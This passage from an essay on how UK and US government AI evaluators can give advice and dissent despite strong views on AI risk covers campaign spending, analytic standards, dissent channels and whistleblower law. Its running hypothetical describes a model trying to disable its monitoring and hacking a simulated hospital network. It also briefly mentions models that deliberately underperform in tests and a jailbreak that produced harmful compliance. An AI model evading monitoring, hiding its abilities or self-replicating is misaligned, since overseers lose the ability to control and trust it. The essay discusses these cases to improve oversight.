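Members of Congress had also crossed party lines. In 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill requiring developers to submit advanced models for federal testing, including tests for loss of control. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a measure that would have restricted state AI laws.

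The administration's language was more hostile. Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", and David Sacks later accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to win favorable rules. Yet the administration kept testing models for cyber risks. It seems to object to regulation and to particular people more than to the idea that models can be dangerous.

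Campaign spending by two super PAC networks in the 2026 midterms tested this question. A Democrat and a Republican, both former members of Congress, founded Public First, which received large sums from Anthropic. Leading the Future received money from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that each network had one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. NDTV Profit published the fullest tally of the results.

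| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stronger AI safeguards | Light federal rules that override state laws |
| Spending | More than $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled |

Leading the Future's better record mostly reflects its choice of safe seats. The totals are also uncertain, since a tracker Stan cited shows all AI super PACs spending $79 million across 68 seats, well below the sum of the two figures.

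Both networks spent most heavily inside the Democratic Party. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from federal records that they spent $21.3 million on one primary in New York, out of $50.7 million on all primaries. Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First supported him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's biggest victory did not produce an opponent of regulation.

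In November, most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost, according to Fortune's count, which Stan cited. Leading the Future's allies spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican senator in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". The losses are weak evidence of how voters saw AI, because Republicans did badly everywhere that year. The Straits Times' *US midterms* pointed to the cost of living, the war in Iran and the usual losses of a president's party.

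*Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reported that some winning Democratic candidates had campaigned against data centres and that some members of Congress had promised to investigate technology companies. According to NDTV Profit, the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff used his victory speech to accuse technology bosses of warning about human extinction while building bunkers.

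Other results did not divide along party lines. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reported that most Republican voters also opposed a data centre in their area. Byron Donalds, elected governor of Florida as a Republican, endorsed state AI rules after Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting him. Public First backed the Republican representative Celeste Maloy, who had introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks.

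The sharpest split in 2026 was between two groups of AI companies and investors. This is awkward for evaluators, because one who used to work at Anthropic and favours testing laws now shares a position with a campaign network that Anthropic funds. Britain has had no comparable contest. If more Democrats adopt Ossoff's theme, an American evaluator's warnings will sound more partisan, but they would remain lawful under the Hatch Act as long as she did not aim them at an election.

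### When a technical view becomes a campaign

In *SERIES*, a set of posts based on his book *The Honest Broker*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. describes four roles an expert can take once she has a view. A pure scientist does research and stays out of policy. A science arbiter answers factual questions that a decision-maker asks. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choices, often to the one she prefers. An honest broker sets out the available choices and may add new ones, as a travel website lists flights without telling anyone where to go. Pielke's advocate may support a candidate as well as a policy, so his term is broader than "issue advocacy" under the Hatch Act.

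The evaluator could respond in three ways to the model that tried to disable its monitoring in three runs out of a hundred. As an arbiter, she would tell the minister how often it happened and how sure she is. As a broker, she would explain what would follow if the company released the model now, added more monitoring or waited three months. As an advocate, she would write an article urging the minister to block the release.

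Pielke calls advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy, but he objects to the stealth advocate, who presents a preferred policy as if it followed from science. The claim "The evidence shows that this model can't be released" is a small example, because it conceals a judgment about acceptable risk. Sceptics could make a milder version of the charge against the International AI Safety Report, which in 2026 narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI and left out bias, privacy and copyright. Narrowing the scope was also a value judgment, but the report stated the change openly, and Douglas would allow values to guide the choice of subject.

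The right role for an expert depends on how far people agree about values. Pielke contrasts an approaching tornado with national abortion policy. Everyone in the tornado's path wants to survive, so an expert who shouts "get to the basement" is only supplying information. Research can't settle abortion policy, because people disagree about what matters. A model that is about to disable a hospital network is like the tornado, and few people would complain if an official urged the minister to shut it down. Whether to slow AI development for a decade is much closer to abortion policy, because people disagree about both the danger and the value of what would be lost by delaying.

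If the evaluator goes public on that larger question, her test results remain just as accurate, but her audience's reasons for trusting them change. Pielke (2007), in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, warned that politics will overshadow science if people simply map science onto existing political positions. He also thinks committees are best suited to arbitration and brokering, since one person rarely sees an issue from every side. If an evaluator campaigned for a testing law last year, a minister who opposed it will want a second laboratory to repeat her next three alarming runs, even if she reports them with perfect care.

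## How can an official put a strong view on AI risk into official advice?

An evaluator who stays out of public campaigns still has a lot of influence over official advice. She helps choose which tests to run, which results should trigger a warning, which options reach the minister and how certain the advice sounds. A strong view on AI risk can affect all of these choices. Relying on that view counts as informed judgment if other people can see what she did and why, but it becomes steering if she hides a choice or makes it to get a particular answer.

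### Where a strong view can enter

Suppose UK AISI has time for only two of four possible tests on a new model, and an evaluator argues for a loss-of-control test because she considers that danger the worst. That is a legitimate use of her values, and the institute openly makes a similar judgment. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) explains that it tracks this danger because the outcome, though uncertain, would be so severe. She would be slanting the advice if she dropped a test because a trial run looked reassuring, or presented two tests with alarming results as a full examination. She should list what she did not test, and run a hacking test instead if ministers prefer it.

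Thresholds are easier to abuse because they look technical. If a false alarm would cost $10 million and the harm would cost $1 billion, the threshold should be about 1%, but a minister who thinks a delay would cost $100 million should want about 9%. The official can write down both costs before the test and let the minister change them. If she lowers the threshold after seeing the results, she is steering the decision, even if she believes the lower figure is right.

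An official drafting options may be tempted to surround her favourite with unrealistic ones. A minister offered a choice between doing nothing, banning advanced AI and delaying one model for six months has only one realistic option. The official can guard against this by asking a colleague who favours a rival option to write that part of the paper.

Proposing research is probably the best way for officials to act on a strong view about AI risk, because it means acknowledging that the answer is unknown. In the trends report, UK AISI described methods for catching models that deliberately underperform in tests. One method worked well on small models but was less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task. An evaluator who fears that models will hide their abilities therefore has a good case for funding better detection. Her proposal should also state what result would make her stop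 the work, since her own team would benefit from the money.

### Standards from intelligence analysis

Intelligence analysts also have to warn leaders about dangers that nobody can measure. In 2002 American agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, in an estimate that didn't define the terms it used to express confidence. Congress then required the agencies to meet standards for analysis. According to *IC Analytic Standards*, the agencies' own summary, the agencies adopted the standards in 2007 and the director of national intelligence last approved them in 2023.

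The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, sets standards for their analysts in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts must not let a preference for a policy influence their judgments. They should separate information from assumptions, name signs that would change their conclusions, and consider other explanations, especially when an unlikely event could do great damage. They should not avoid a difficult judgment for fear of being wrong. This last standard matters for an evaluator who worries about sounding alarmist.

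The directive also separates likelihood, the chance that something will happen, from confidence, the strength of the grounds for that estimate. Someone can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. The evaluator's estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe deserves low confidence because it lacks past cases to draw on. Analysts must not state a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, since readers tend to confuse them.

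Britain's equivalent, the Probability Yardstick, also attaches fixed terms to ranges of probability. Defence Intelligence developed the original version in the early 2000s, according to a UK government news story.

| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
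| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

British intelligence analysts express likelihood in words because a figure such as 55% would suggest more precision than their evidence allows, according to the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The guidance also warns against sentences like "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which sound like a judgment without committing the analyst to one. Analysts also rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on their information, their methods and how fast the subject is changing.

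Officials in Washington would describe the evaluator's 10% estimate as "very unlikely", and officials in London would describe it as "highly unlikely". Few people would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing, but a minister might stop reading at either phrase.

These standards bind only intelligence analysts. An evaluator who writes intelligence assessments at the NSA must follow the American standard, but an evaluator at the US testing centre does not have to. The testing bodies are free to adopt the standards too.

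### Who checks the analysis

The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025) gives British officials broader guidance on all kinds of analysis. AQuA stands for analytical quality assurance. Nicholas Macpherson, then the Treasury's top official, led a review of government models after errors ruined a rail franchise competition in 2012, and the book's first edition followed that review.

The guidance divides the work among four roles. A commissioner asks the question and signs off a specification, which should state the acceptable level of risk. An analyst designs and does the work. An assurer checks it, and an approver confirms that the checking was adequate. One person may sometimes hold several roles, but the analyst and the assurer must be different people.

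A minister or senior official should agree the warning threshold before the evaluator runs the test. The evaluator should also log her assumptions, recording who made each one, why, how much it affects the answer and who approved it. If she assumes that a model behaves worse in the real world than in tests, a sceptic can find that assumption and remove it.

The arrangement is weaker in a small field. An assurer who did not work on the test counts as independent, even if he trained at the same nonprofit as the evaluator and worries about the same catastrophe. He would catch an arithmetic mistake but might share all of the evaluator's assumptions. A report on loss of control would benefit from at least one assurer who thinks the danger is overblown.

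### One briefing, written twice

Suppose the evaluator works at UK AISI and must brief a minister before a company releases a model. In her tests the model tried to disable its monitoring in three runs out of a hundred. In a separate simulation it broke into a hospital network in four attempts out of ten, with nobody defending the network. Her first draft, written late at night, reads:

> Our tests show that this model is extremely dangerous. It repeatedly tried to escape human oversight, and it can hack hospitals. There is a 10% chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe, and with eight billion lives at stake, no responsible government could accept that. Ministers must get the company to delay the release by six months.

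The minister can't tell from the draft what the institute found, though nothing in it is an outright lie. The official wrote "repeatedly" for something that happened three times in a hundred, and "can hack hospitals" without mentioning that there were no defenders. The 10% is her personal forecast for all AI this century and is based only slightly on the tests of this model. She has also decided for the minister how to weigh eight billion lives against the technology's benefits, and by writing "must" she presents that choice as an instruction.

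Her second draft uses the Probability Yardstick and shows who is responsible for each part.

| Part | Text | Whose judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Main message | It is unlikely (about 25–35%) that criminals will use this model to disrupt a British hospital within a year of its release. | The institute's |
| Confidence | Our confidence in this estimate is low, because we have not tested the model against live defenders. | The institute's |
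| Findings | The model broke into a simulated, undefended hospital network in 4 of 10 attempts. It tried to disable its monitoring in 3 of 100 other runs. | The test team's, checked by a colleague |
| Another explanation | A badly worded instruction may have caused the three monitoring attempts. A rerun would take two weeks. | The colleague's |
| Long-term forecast | The lead evaluator puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10%. Other experts' estimates range from below 1% to well above 10%. | Each expert's own |
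| Options | Take no action, or ask the company to add monitoring, wait two weeks for the rerun, or wait six months. | The team's, for the minister to choose from |
| Trade-off | Waiting would protect hospitals from attack for longer, but would also deny them a tool for finding their own security flaws. | The minister's to weigh |
| Recommendation | If you would accept a short delay to learn more about the danger, ask for two weeks. | The team's, conditional on the minister's priorities |

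The advice still includes a recommendation, because British ministers usually expect one from officials. Because of the "if", the minister can see which value judgment the recommendation rests on. The evaluator could reasonably leave out her long-term forecast, which has little to do with this model. If the minister asks for it, the evaluator should present it as her own, alongside other people's forecasts.

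A colleague who thinks talk of catastrophe is absurd should be able to sign the second draft. He would also need to avoid slanting the advice in the opposite direction from the first draft, by writing that the model "behaved well in 97% of runs" and that "speculative fears" are no reason for delay.

The second draft is longer, and a busy minister may read only the top row. The American directive calls for the main message first, so that row has to be fair on its own. The top row here mentions hospitals but not the attempts to disable monitoring, and another evaluator might reasonably include both. Labels don't remove this kind of judgment, but they make it easier for a colleague to challenge.

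### How the two governments describe the risk

For its first two years, UK AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In the trends report, the institute separated findings from forecasts and told readers not to treat the report as a forecast. It found that the best models' success rate on tests of skills needed for self-replication had risen from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025, but judged that models were unlikely to succeed at this in real conditions. The summary at the front was a little less careful, giving the rise without mentioning that the figures covered 11 of the institute's 20 tests.

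UK AISI described the worst case as "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" and noted that many experts take the possibility seriously. It gave no probability, which avoids presenting a guess as a finding. But a minister can't tell from "many experts" whether those experts put the chance at one in five or one in five thousand, or how many others disagree. A range of published estimates would have been just as neutral and more useful.

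The National Risk Register, the public version of the government's secret assessment of national dangers, has mostly left catastrophic AI risk to other documents. AI first appeared in the 2023 edition, and Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that it was "barely mentioned", according to Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023). Three years later, Jones presented the update to Parliament as a minister. The government mentioned AI as a reason for adding new cyberattack risks in the Cabinet Office's announcement, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*.

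There is an administrative reason for this. In *Climate Change*, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2025) told Parliament that the register covers sudden emergencies likely to occur within two to five years. When an MP asked the following February whether it would include loss of control, Jarvis (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the 2025 edition treated AI as a "chronic", or long-term, risk, and that the science department kept a separate AI risk register with loss-of-control scenarios. The classification is defensible, but emergency planners who read only the main register could miss the scenario that worries the evaluator most.

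American reports have kept closer to test results. The US centre and its British counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024 and called their findings preliminary because they had limited time. In September 2025 the centre reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common way to get round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Lutnick used the announcement to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. As commerce secretary he was entitled to draw that conclusion, and readers could separate it from the percentages. Since the White House curbed the centre's publications in 2026, outsiders have had fewer reports to judge.

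British official advice became much more pointed in late 2026, when UK AISI officials wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. He told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the institute believed, though it was not certain, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). This is a strong view, though the officials applied it only "on the current course". But as Burnham relayed it, the warning contained the kind of "could" that the yardstick guidance discourages. Parliament would have learned more from a judgment that this was "likely", with moderate confidence.

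In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called a major cyberattack on Britain "likely, if not inevitable", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. On the yardstick "likely" means about 55–75%, while "inevitable" means 100%. Ministers don't have to write like analysts, but an official drafting an assessment would have to choose between the two terms.

### Does neutral wording hide small chances of disaster?

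People who fear a catastrophe have good reason to distrust these scales. "Remote chance" covers both a 4% risk and a one-in-a-million risk. If the event would kill all 8 billion people, expected deaths would be 320 million at 4% and 8,000 at one in a million. An official who used the same phrase for both would be following the yardstick but withholding the most important fact, which is how large the risk is. Her careful tone might also reassure a minister who expects warnings of serious danger to sound alarmed.

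She can easily fix part of this problem by adding a number or a range whenever the likelihood is below 5%, and describing the harm separately. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) already assesses the likelihood and potential impact of each risk. Very small probabilities are the hardest to estimate, so she might write "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20, with low confidence". A range that wide reflects her uncertainty, and it is still useful because even its lower end would justify spending money on better tests.

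The harder part of the objection is that a minister who reads all this may still be unconcerned. Defenders of neutral wording reply that weighing the risk is the minister's job, or the political appointee's in Washington. Burnham made a similar point when he said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments", according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). Voters can remove a minister who accepts too much risk, but not an evaluator who exaggerated a risk to stop him from accepting it.

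That reply assumes that ministers pay attention, and Burnham's change of mind is mixed evidence that they do. In The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, the journalist Tom Ough attributed his sudden concern to the institute's letter and to a cyberattack on the welfare department. If the letter persuaded him, officials can persuade a prime minister while admitting uncertainty. If the attack did, careful advice may have little effect until something goes wrong, and that would be too late if what went wrong was an irreversible loss of control.

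Exaggerating a risk would be a poor way to get ministers' attention, because those who caught an evaluator doing so would discount her next warning, even if it was accurate. She would do better to put the worst case in the first paragraph, with its probability and how confident she is in that estimate, and to ask for a meeting if nobody responds.

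## What can an official do when told to carry out an AI policy they think dangerous?

Suppose the evaluator who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% recommends more tests for loss of control. The minister, or in Washington the commerce secretary, reads her advice but tells the testers to drop that work and help government departments adopt new models instead. In both countries the evaluator normally has to carry out the decision, though she may object through official routes first. In some cases the law protects her if she goes further.

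### The duty to carry out lawful decisions

The UK Civil Service Code forbids officials to "frustrate the implementation of policies once decisions are taken" by refusing to act or by quietly doing nothing. An official who has used the complaint procedures and still feels unable to follow her instructions has to resign. American career officials have no single code like this, but an agency can discipline or dismiss someone who refuses a lawful order.

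The democratic argument for the duty is that such choices belong to people voters can remove. Civil Service World has explained the British version by saying that only a minister has the democratic mandate to take risks with public funds. Ministers use the same authority to take risks with lives when they set speed limits or hospital budgets. The evaluator could object that a loss of control would also kill people abroad, who never voted for her minister, but they did not choose the evaluator either.

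An official's duty to carry out policy covers only lawful decisions. The British Code requires officials to obey the law, so she may refuse to tell Parliament that a test found nothing when it found something. The UK's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill*, which had not become law by July 2026, would also create an offence of misleading the public. American law protects a federal employee who refuses an order that would require her to break a law, rule or regulation, though she takes the risk of being wrong about what the law requires. An order to stop testing for loss of control is probably lawful in both countries, even if she thinks it reckless.

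British officials tested the meaning of "lawful" in 2024. The Conservative government wanted to send asylum seekers to Rwanda, but an order from the European Court of Human Rights had stopped the first flight in 2022. New guidance told officials to refer any such order to a minister and follow the minister's instructions, even if that broke international law, according to Civil Service World's *Guidance telling civil servants to ignore ECHR rulings on Rwanda flights*. The FDA, a union for senior officials, sued the government because the Code requires officials to uphold the law.

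The High Court ruled against the union in July 2024. Parliament had just passed an act that let ministers decide whether to comply with these orders, so an official who carried out a minister's decision would not breach the Code. The incoming Labour government scrapped the scheme within days. After this ruling, an evaluator could not assume that a minister's breach of an international agreement on AI safety would release her from her duty, although a court might decide differently without an act like the Rwanda one.

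### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The best-known official route for dissent is the Dissent Channel, which the State Department set up during the Vietnam War. Any American employee of the department can use it to object to foreign policy. The policy planning staff passes each message to the secretary of state and a few other senior officials. The staff must acknowledge the message within two working days and send a full reply within 30 to 60 working days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State’s “Dissent Channel”* (2017). The rules forbid reprisals, and the department's inspector general investigates abuses.

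According to Berndt and Holzer's *The State Department Dissent Channel*, diplomats sent an average of almost nine dissent messages a year between 1972 and 2017. The Congressional Research Service examined the few that had become public and concluded that they rarely changed policy. In 1971 Archer Blood, the consul general in Dhaka, and members of his staff urged President Nixon to act against the mass killing in what is now Bangladesh. The administration kept supporting Pakistan and pressed for Blood's transfer to Washington. The main exception is a 1992 message on Bosnia, which some credit with helping to bring about the 1995 peace agreement.

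Berndt and Holzer take a more favourable view, arguing that messages have led the department to review policies, change timetables and consult more people, even when it did not reverse the policy. Holzer once oversaw the channel, and outsiders can't check the claim because most of the messages remain secret. But the two accounts are compatible, because a message can delay or soften a policy without ending it.

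The State Department's Dissent Channel accepts forecasts, which matters for an official worried about AI. In July 2021, 23 diplomats at the embassy in Kabul used it to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. The secretary of state reportedly read the message shortly after it arrived. The government fell about a month later, before a full reply was due.

The protection also depends on who runs the department. The American Foreign Service Association (AFSA), the diplomats' union, surveyed its members in late 2026 and received 1,061 responses. Some respondents said that their reports had to match Washington's political views and that unwelcome news went unreported (AFSA, *Trust is Gone*, 2026). People with grievances were probably more likely to respond, but a dissent channel would be most useful, and most frightening to use, in the conditions they described.

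### Technical dissent at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has a process for technical disagreements. An employee who disagrees with a draft can file a "nonconcurrence". Once the agency has settled its position, an employee or contractor can file a Differing Professional Opinion. A panel reviews the issue and reports to a senior manager, who makes a decision that the dissenter can appeal. The agency's policy forbids retaliation.

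The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used to be slow to review formal dissent from its staff. In late 2016 an emergency diesel generator exploded during a test at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona. The NRC let the reactor run with only one such generator, at first for up to 21 days and then for up to 62. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum 2017) describes how staff filed formal opinions against these approvals. The agency later aimed to handle each opinion within 135 business days, or about six months, but often took longer. A review at that speed would end long after the reactor had stopped relying on one generator.

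In March 2026 the NRC cut the target to between 11 and 21 business days, and to between 11 and 15 for a nonconcurrence, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Staff assigned to a case now work on nothing else until they finish. The agency also ranks objections by safety importance and spends more effort on the serious ones. Its executive director for operations, Mike King, said that staff used the process ten times a year or fewer and that many of the issues mattered little for safety. The changes followed a law and an executive order that aimed to speed up the agency's work, and it is too early to tell whether the faster reviews will be as thorough.

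The NRC must decide on the objection, whereas the State Department only has to reply to the person who raised it. In *Stifling Dissent* (2020), the watchdog group POGO similarly distinguished channels that report dissent from channels that resolve it. It reviewed channels at six agencies and found few public cases in which dissent had changed a policy. Many employees told POGO that the channels wasted their time or that they feared retaliation, though some who had used the channels reported no retaliation.

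### Complaints under the Civil Service Code

A British official who believes her instructions conflict with the Code should first tell her line manager or a "nominated officer", someone in her department who advises staff on the Code. The department must consider the concern and make sure that nobody penalises her for raising it, but the Code sets no deadline for a reply. If the answer does not satisfy her, she can go to the Civil Service Commission, which can investigate and make recommendations.

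The Civil Service Commission has rarely investigated a complaint. Only three of the 120 it received in 2023–24 were valid (Markson, *Just 2.5% of civil service code appeals made last year were valid*, 2024). It closed one because the complainant did not follow up, and sent the other two back because their departments had not considered them yet. It investigated none in 2024 or in the first 11 months of 2025, when it turned away another 196 (Civil Service Commission, *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends*, 2025).

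These figures mean there is no recent record of the commission making a department change course. They do not show that it ignores good complaints. Many complaints came from members of the public, who are not allowed to make them, or concerned bullying and other personnel matters. Departments may also settle serious cases themselves.

The Code also covers only some of what might worry the evaluator. Leaving the three monitoring attempts out of a report would breach it, but deciding to stop looking for such behaviour would not, because ministers can make a bad decision without breaching the Code. The Civil Service Commission (2026) warned that complaints made directly to it carry no statutory whistleblower protection.

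### Ministerial directions

The most senior British officials have a stronger way to object. Each department has an accounting officer, usually its permanent secretary, who answers to Parliament for its spending. If a proposal fails the Treasury's tests of regularity, propriety, value for money or feasibility, the accounting officer must ask the minister for a written direction to proceed. The official then carries out the policy, and the minister takes responsibility for it.

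In 2022 Matthew Rycroft, the top official at the Home Office, asked for a ministerial direction on the Rwanda scheme because he doubted the evidence that it would deter enough people to be worth its cost. Home Secretary Priti Patel gave one and the policy went ahead. A policy always goes ahead once a minister issues a direction, so the system can only affect policy before then. According to the Institute for Government, ministers who hear that a policy may be poor value usually choose something else. Directions averaged fewer than three a year in the decade before 2020, when the pandemic pushed the number to 19. Prospect's *No minister* pointed out that nobody knows how many bad policies the threat of a direction has stopped. Asking for one may also damage a permanent secretary's career.

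The government normally publishes directions. If it keeps one secret, the accounting officer must still show it to the chairs of two parliamentary committees, according to Parallel Parliament. Showing a direction only to the chairs would be useful for AI, because publishing a document that explains a flaw in a model might help attackers.

An evaluator cannot ask for a ministerial direction herself. She would have to persuade the permanent secretary of the Cabinet Office, which UK AISI is now part of, to ask for one, and her argument would have to be about money. Spending £50 million on an AI system that might disable hospitals could well fail the value-for-money test. But letting a company release the same system costs the department nothing, so the most dangerous decision might not qualify for a direction.

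### What whistleblower law protects

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects US federal employees who disclose information they reasonably believe shows a breach of law, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Employees can take the information to the Office of Special Counsel, which can make the agency investigate, or to an inspector general. If their managers punish them for this, they can seek a remedy from the Merit Systems Protection Board.

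An official may even go to the press, unless a statute specifically forbids the disclosure or the information is classified. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government planned to take marshals off certain long flights during a hijacking alert. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the law could protect him, because only an agency regulation had forbidden the disclosure. An AI evaluator could disclose less, since a criminal statute forbids officials to reveal companies' trade secrets, and test results often contain them.

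Under a 2012 amendment, an evaluator can blow the whistle on the censorship of research if the censorship could cause a serious danger. Disagreement with a lawful policy decision does not count as whistleblowing unless the employee reasonably believes that the decision involves one of the listed wrongs or dangers.

In Britain, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects whistleblowers who meet its conditions. The worker must reasonably believe that she is acting in the public interest and that her information tends to show, for example, a crime, a breach of a legal duty, or that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". Workers get protection most easily when they tell their employer. A worker who goes to the press must meet further conditions, such as having told her employer first or having good reason to fear punishment. The Act does not protect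 disclosures that are themselves crimes, for instance under the Official Secrets Act.

The law can protect an official who gives information to the press. Josie Stewart, a Foreign Office official, gave the BBC information about the chaotic evacuation from Kabul in 2021, and the department dismissed her. An employment tribunal ruled in 2025 that the law protected her disclosure and that the dismissal was unfair. The ruling does not bind other tribunals, and it concerned events that had already happened rather than a future risk.

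### Would a forecast of catastrophe qualify?

A 10% forecast of harm would probably not, on its own, count as a "substantial and specific danger" under US whistleblower law. The leading case involves Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, who lost her job after telling the *Washington Post* that staff shortages were making parks and roads less safe. In 2008 an appeals court said judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could come and how bad it would be. Harm that could happen only under speculative conditions does not count. Chambers eventually won her job back.

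The evaluator's forecast is as strong as possible on the third factor, since nothing is worse than everyone dying. But she puts the likelihood at one in ten over the rest of the century, other experts put it far lower, and she can't describe a particular chain of events that would lead to it. A judge could therefore reasonably call the forecast speculative.

The British wording is slightly more favourable to the evaluator. In *Kraus v Penson* (2003), a tribunal held that "likely" means more probable than not, so a 10% chance is not enough. But the act's test is whether someone is likely to be *endangered*, not whether she is likely to be harmed. Someone forced to play Russian roulette is certainly in danger, though she will probably survive. The evaluator could make the same argument about AI, but a tribunal would still want facts to support it, and *Kraus* would make it harder to win.

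Documented test results are much stronger evidence in both countries. Compare two disclosures she might make to her department or to the Office of Special Counsel:

- "Ministers are gambling with human extinction, and I think there is a 10% chance they'll lose."
- "This model broke into a simulated hospital network in four attempts out of ten. The company will release it on Monday without the safeguard it promised, and my director has removed the result from our report."

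In the second disclosure she describes a particular model, harm and date, and alleges that someone suppressed a finding, which may count even if nobody is ever hurt. The law therefore helps most after something has visibly gone wrong in a test or an office. That is a reasonable way to discourage false alarms, but it gives little protection to an official who mainly fears a disaster that comes without warning.

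### Staff who dissented together

Officials sometimes try to protect themselves by objecting in large numbers. In January 2017, nearly 1,000 State Department employees signed a Dissent Channel message against President Trump's ban on travel from seven mostly Muslim countries. So many people handled the text that it leaked. Trump's press secretary said they should "get with the program or they can go". The department doesn't appear to have punished them for signing, but according to the Congressional Research Service, the message did not change the policy.

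In June 2025 more than 300 employees of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), some anonymously, signed a public declaration criticising cuts to research grants. They modelled it on a 2020 declaration against pandemic lockdowns that the NIH's new director, Jay Bhattacharya, had co-written. He disputed their claims but called respectful dissent productive, and later met some of them. In November the agency put one of the organisers, Jenna Norton, on leave, which she considered retaliation.

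Three weeks after the NIH declaration, employees of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published their own, accusing the agency of ignoring science to benefit polluters. Within days, the EPA put about 140 signatories on leave, accusing them of undermining the administration's agenda. It later dismissed several and suspended others without pay. The agency objected that some signatories had used their official titles. Some of those dismissed appealed, arguing that the First Amendment protected them.

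The two declarations were similar in form and timing, so the scientists were probably treated differently more because of who led their agencies than because of what they wrote. Officials who sign a future letter would have to guess how their leaders would react.

British officials have mostly kept such letters internal. In May 2025 more than 300 Foreign Office staff wrote to the foreign secretary, David Lammy, questioning arms sales to Israel and saying they feared Britain was complicit in its conduct in Gaza. It was at least the fourth such letter since late 2023. Two senior officials replied, pointing to the department's routes for raising concerns and adding that anyone who profoundly disagreed with policy could resign as an "ultimate recourse". The reply angered some signatories, but it summarised the Code accurately.

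Officials who test AI systems would find it hard to protect themselves by signing a letter in large numbers. Hundreds of people signed each of these documents, while UK AISI has a little over 100 technical staff and the US centre is smaller. A dozen evaluators who signed a letter would be easy to identify, but they would also be hard to replace, which might protect them better than any rule.

### Which route would fit an AI model?

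The right route depends on what exactly the evaluator objects to.

| Her objection | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A manager has cut the three monitoring attempts from a report | Complaint under the Code | Disclosure to the Office of Special Counsel, if the cut could hide a serious danger |
| The report includes the attempts but calls the model safe | Her managers and the colleague who checks the analysis | Her managers |
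| The government is about to install a model with a known flaw in hospitals | Ask the accounting officer to consider seeking a direction | Disclosure to the Office of Special Counsel, if the danger is specific and close |
| The government will not ask a company to delay a release | Advise against it, then comply or resign | Advise against it, then comply or resign |

The second row is the ordinary case of technical dissent, and neither testing body seems to have published a formal procedure for it. The NRC's process would fit best. The evaluator could file a nonconcurrence while the report was still a draft, and two colleagues who had not worked on the test could rerun it and answer her in writing. This would take two or three weeks under the NRC's new timetable, which may still be too slow if a company gives the testers only a few days with a model before release.

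The NRC's safety ranking would be harder to copy. Engineers broadly agree on how a reactor can fail, so they can rank an objection without much argument. In AI, people often disagree about how important a warning about loss of control is, so the ranking would depend on whether the manager shared the evaluator's fears. The testing body could avoid this by agreeing beforehand that certain results, such as any attempt by a model to disable monitoring, always get a full review.

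The procedure would decide only what the testers report. The NRC can refuse to let a reactor run, but UK AISI and the US centre test models under voluntary agreements and do not license them. If an evaluator won her case, the advice would improve, but the minister could still ignore it.

### Guerrilla government

Some officials who lose the argument secretly work against their superiors' wishes. The public administration scholar Rosemary O'Leary calls this "guerrilla government" in *The Ethics of Dissent* (2006). These officials usually stay in their jobs and avoid going public. They may leak documents, work slowly on orders they dislike or ghost-write letters for outside groups.

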